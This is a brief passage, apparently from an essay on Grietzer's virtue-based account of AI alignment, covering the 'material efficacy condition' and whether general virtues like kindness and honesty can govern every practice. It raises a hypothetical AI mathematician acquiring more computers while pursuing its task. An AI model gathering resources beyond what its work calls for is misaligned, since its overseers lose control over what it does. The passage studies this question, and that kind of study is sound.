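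This requires that acting well usually be an effective way to produce more good action, which Grietzer calls the material efficacy condition. The condition is plausible for mathematics, where good proofs help people find others, but it needn't hold in every field. If fraudulent research gets more funding than honest research, success will reinforce fraud.

A practice's boundaries can also be unclear. A mathematician picking up a pen is probably still doing mathematics, but it is less obvious whether an AI mathematician is doing mathematics when it acquires more computers. Grietzer proposes that general virtues such as kindness and honesty should govern how an agent carries out every other practice, including obtaining resources. An AI mathematician would then need a concern for kindness that stayed active while it was working on a proof, and contextual activation alone would not provide that.
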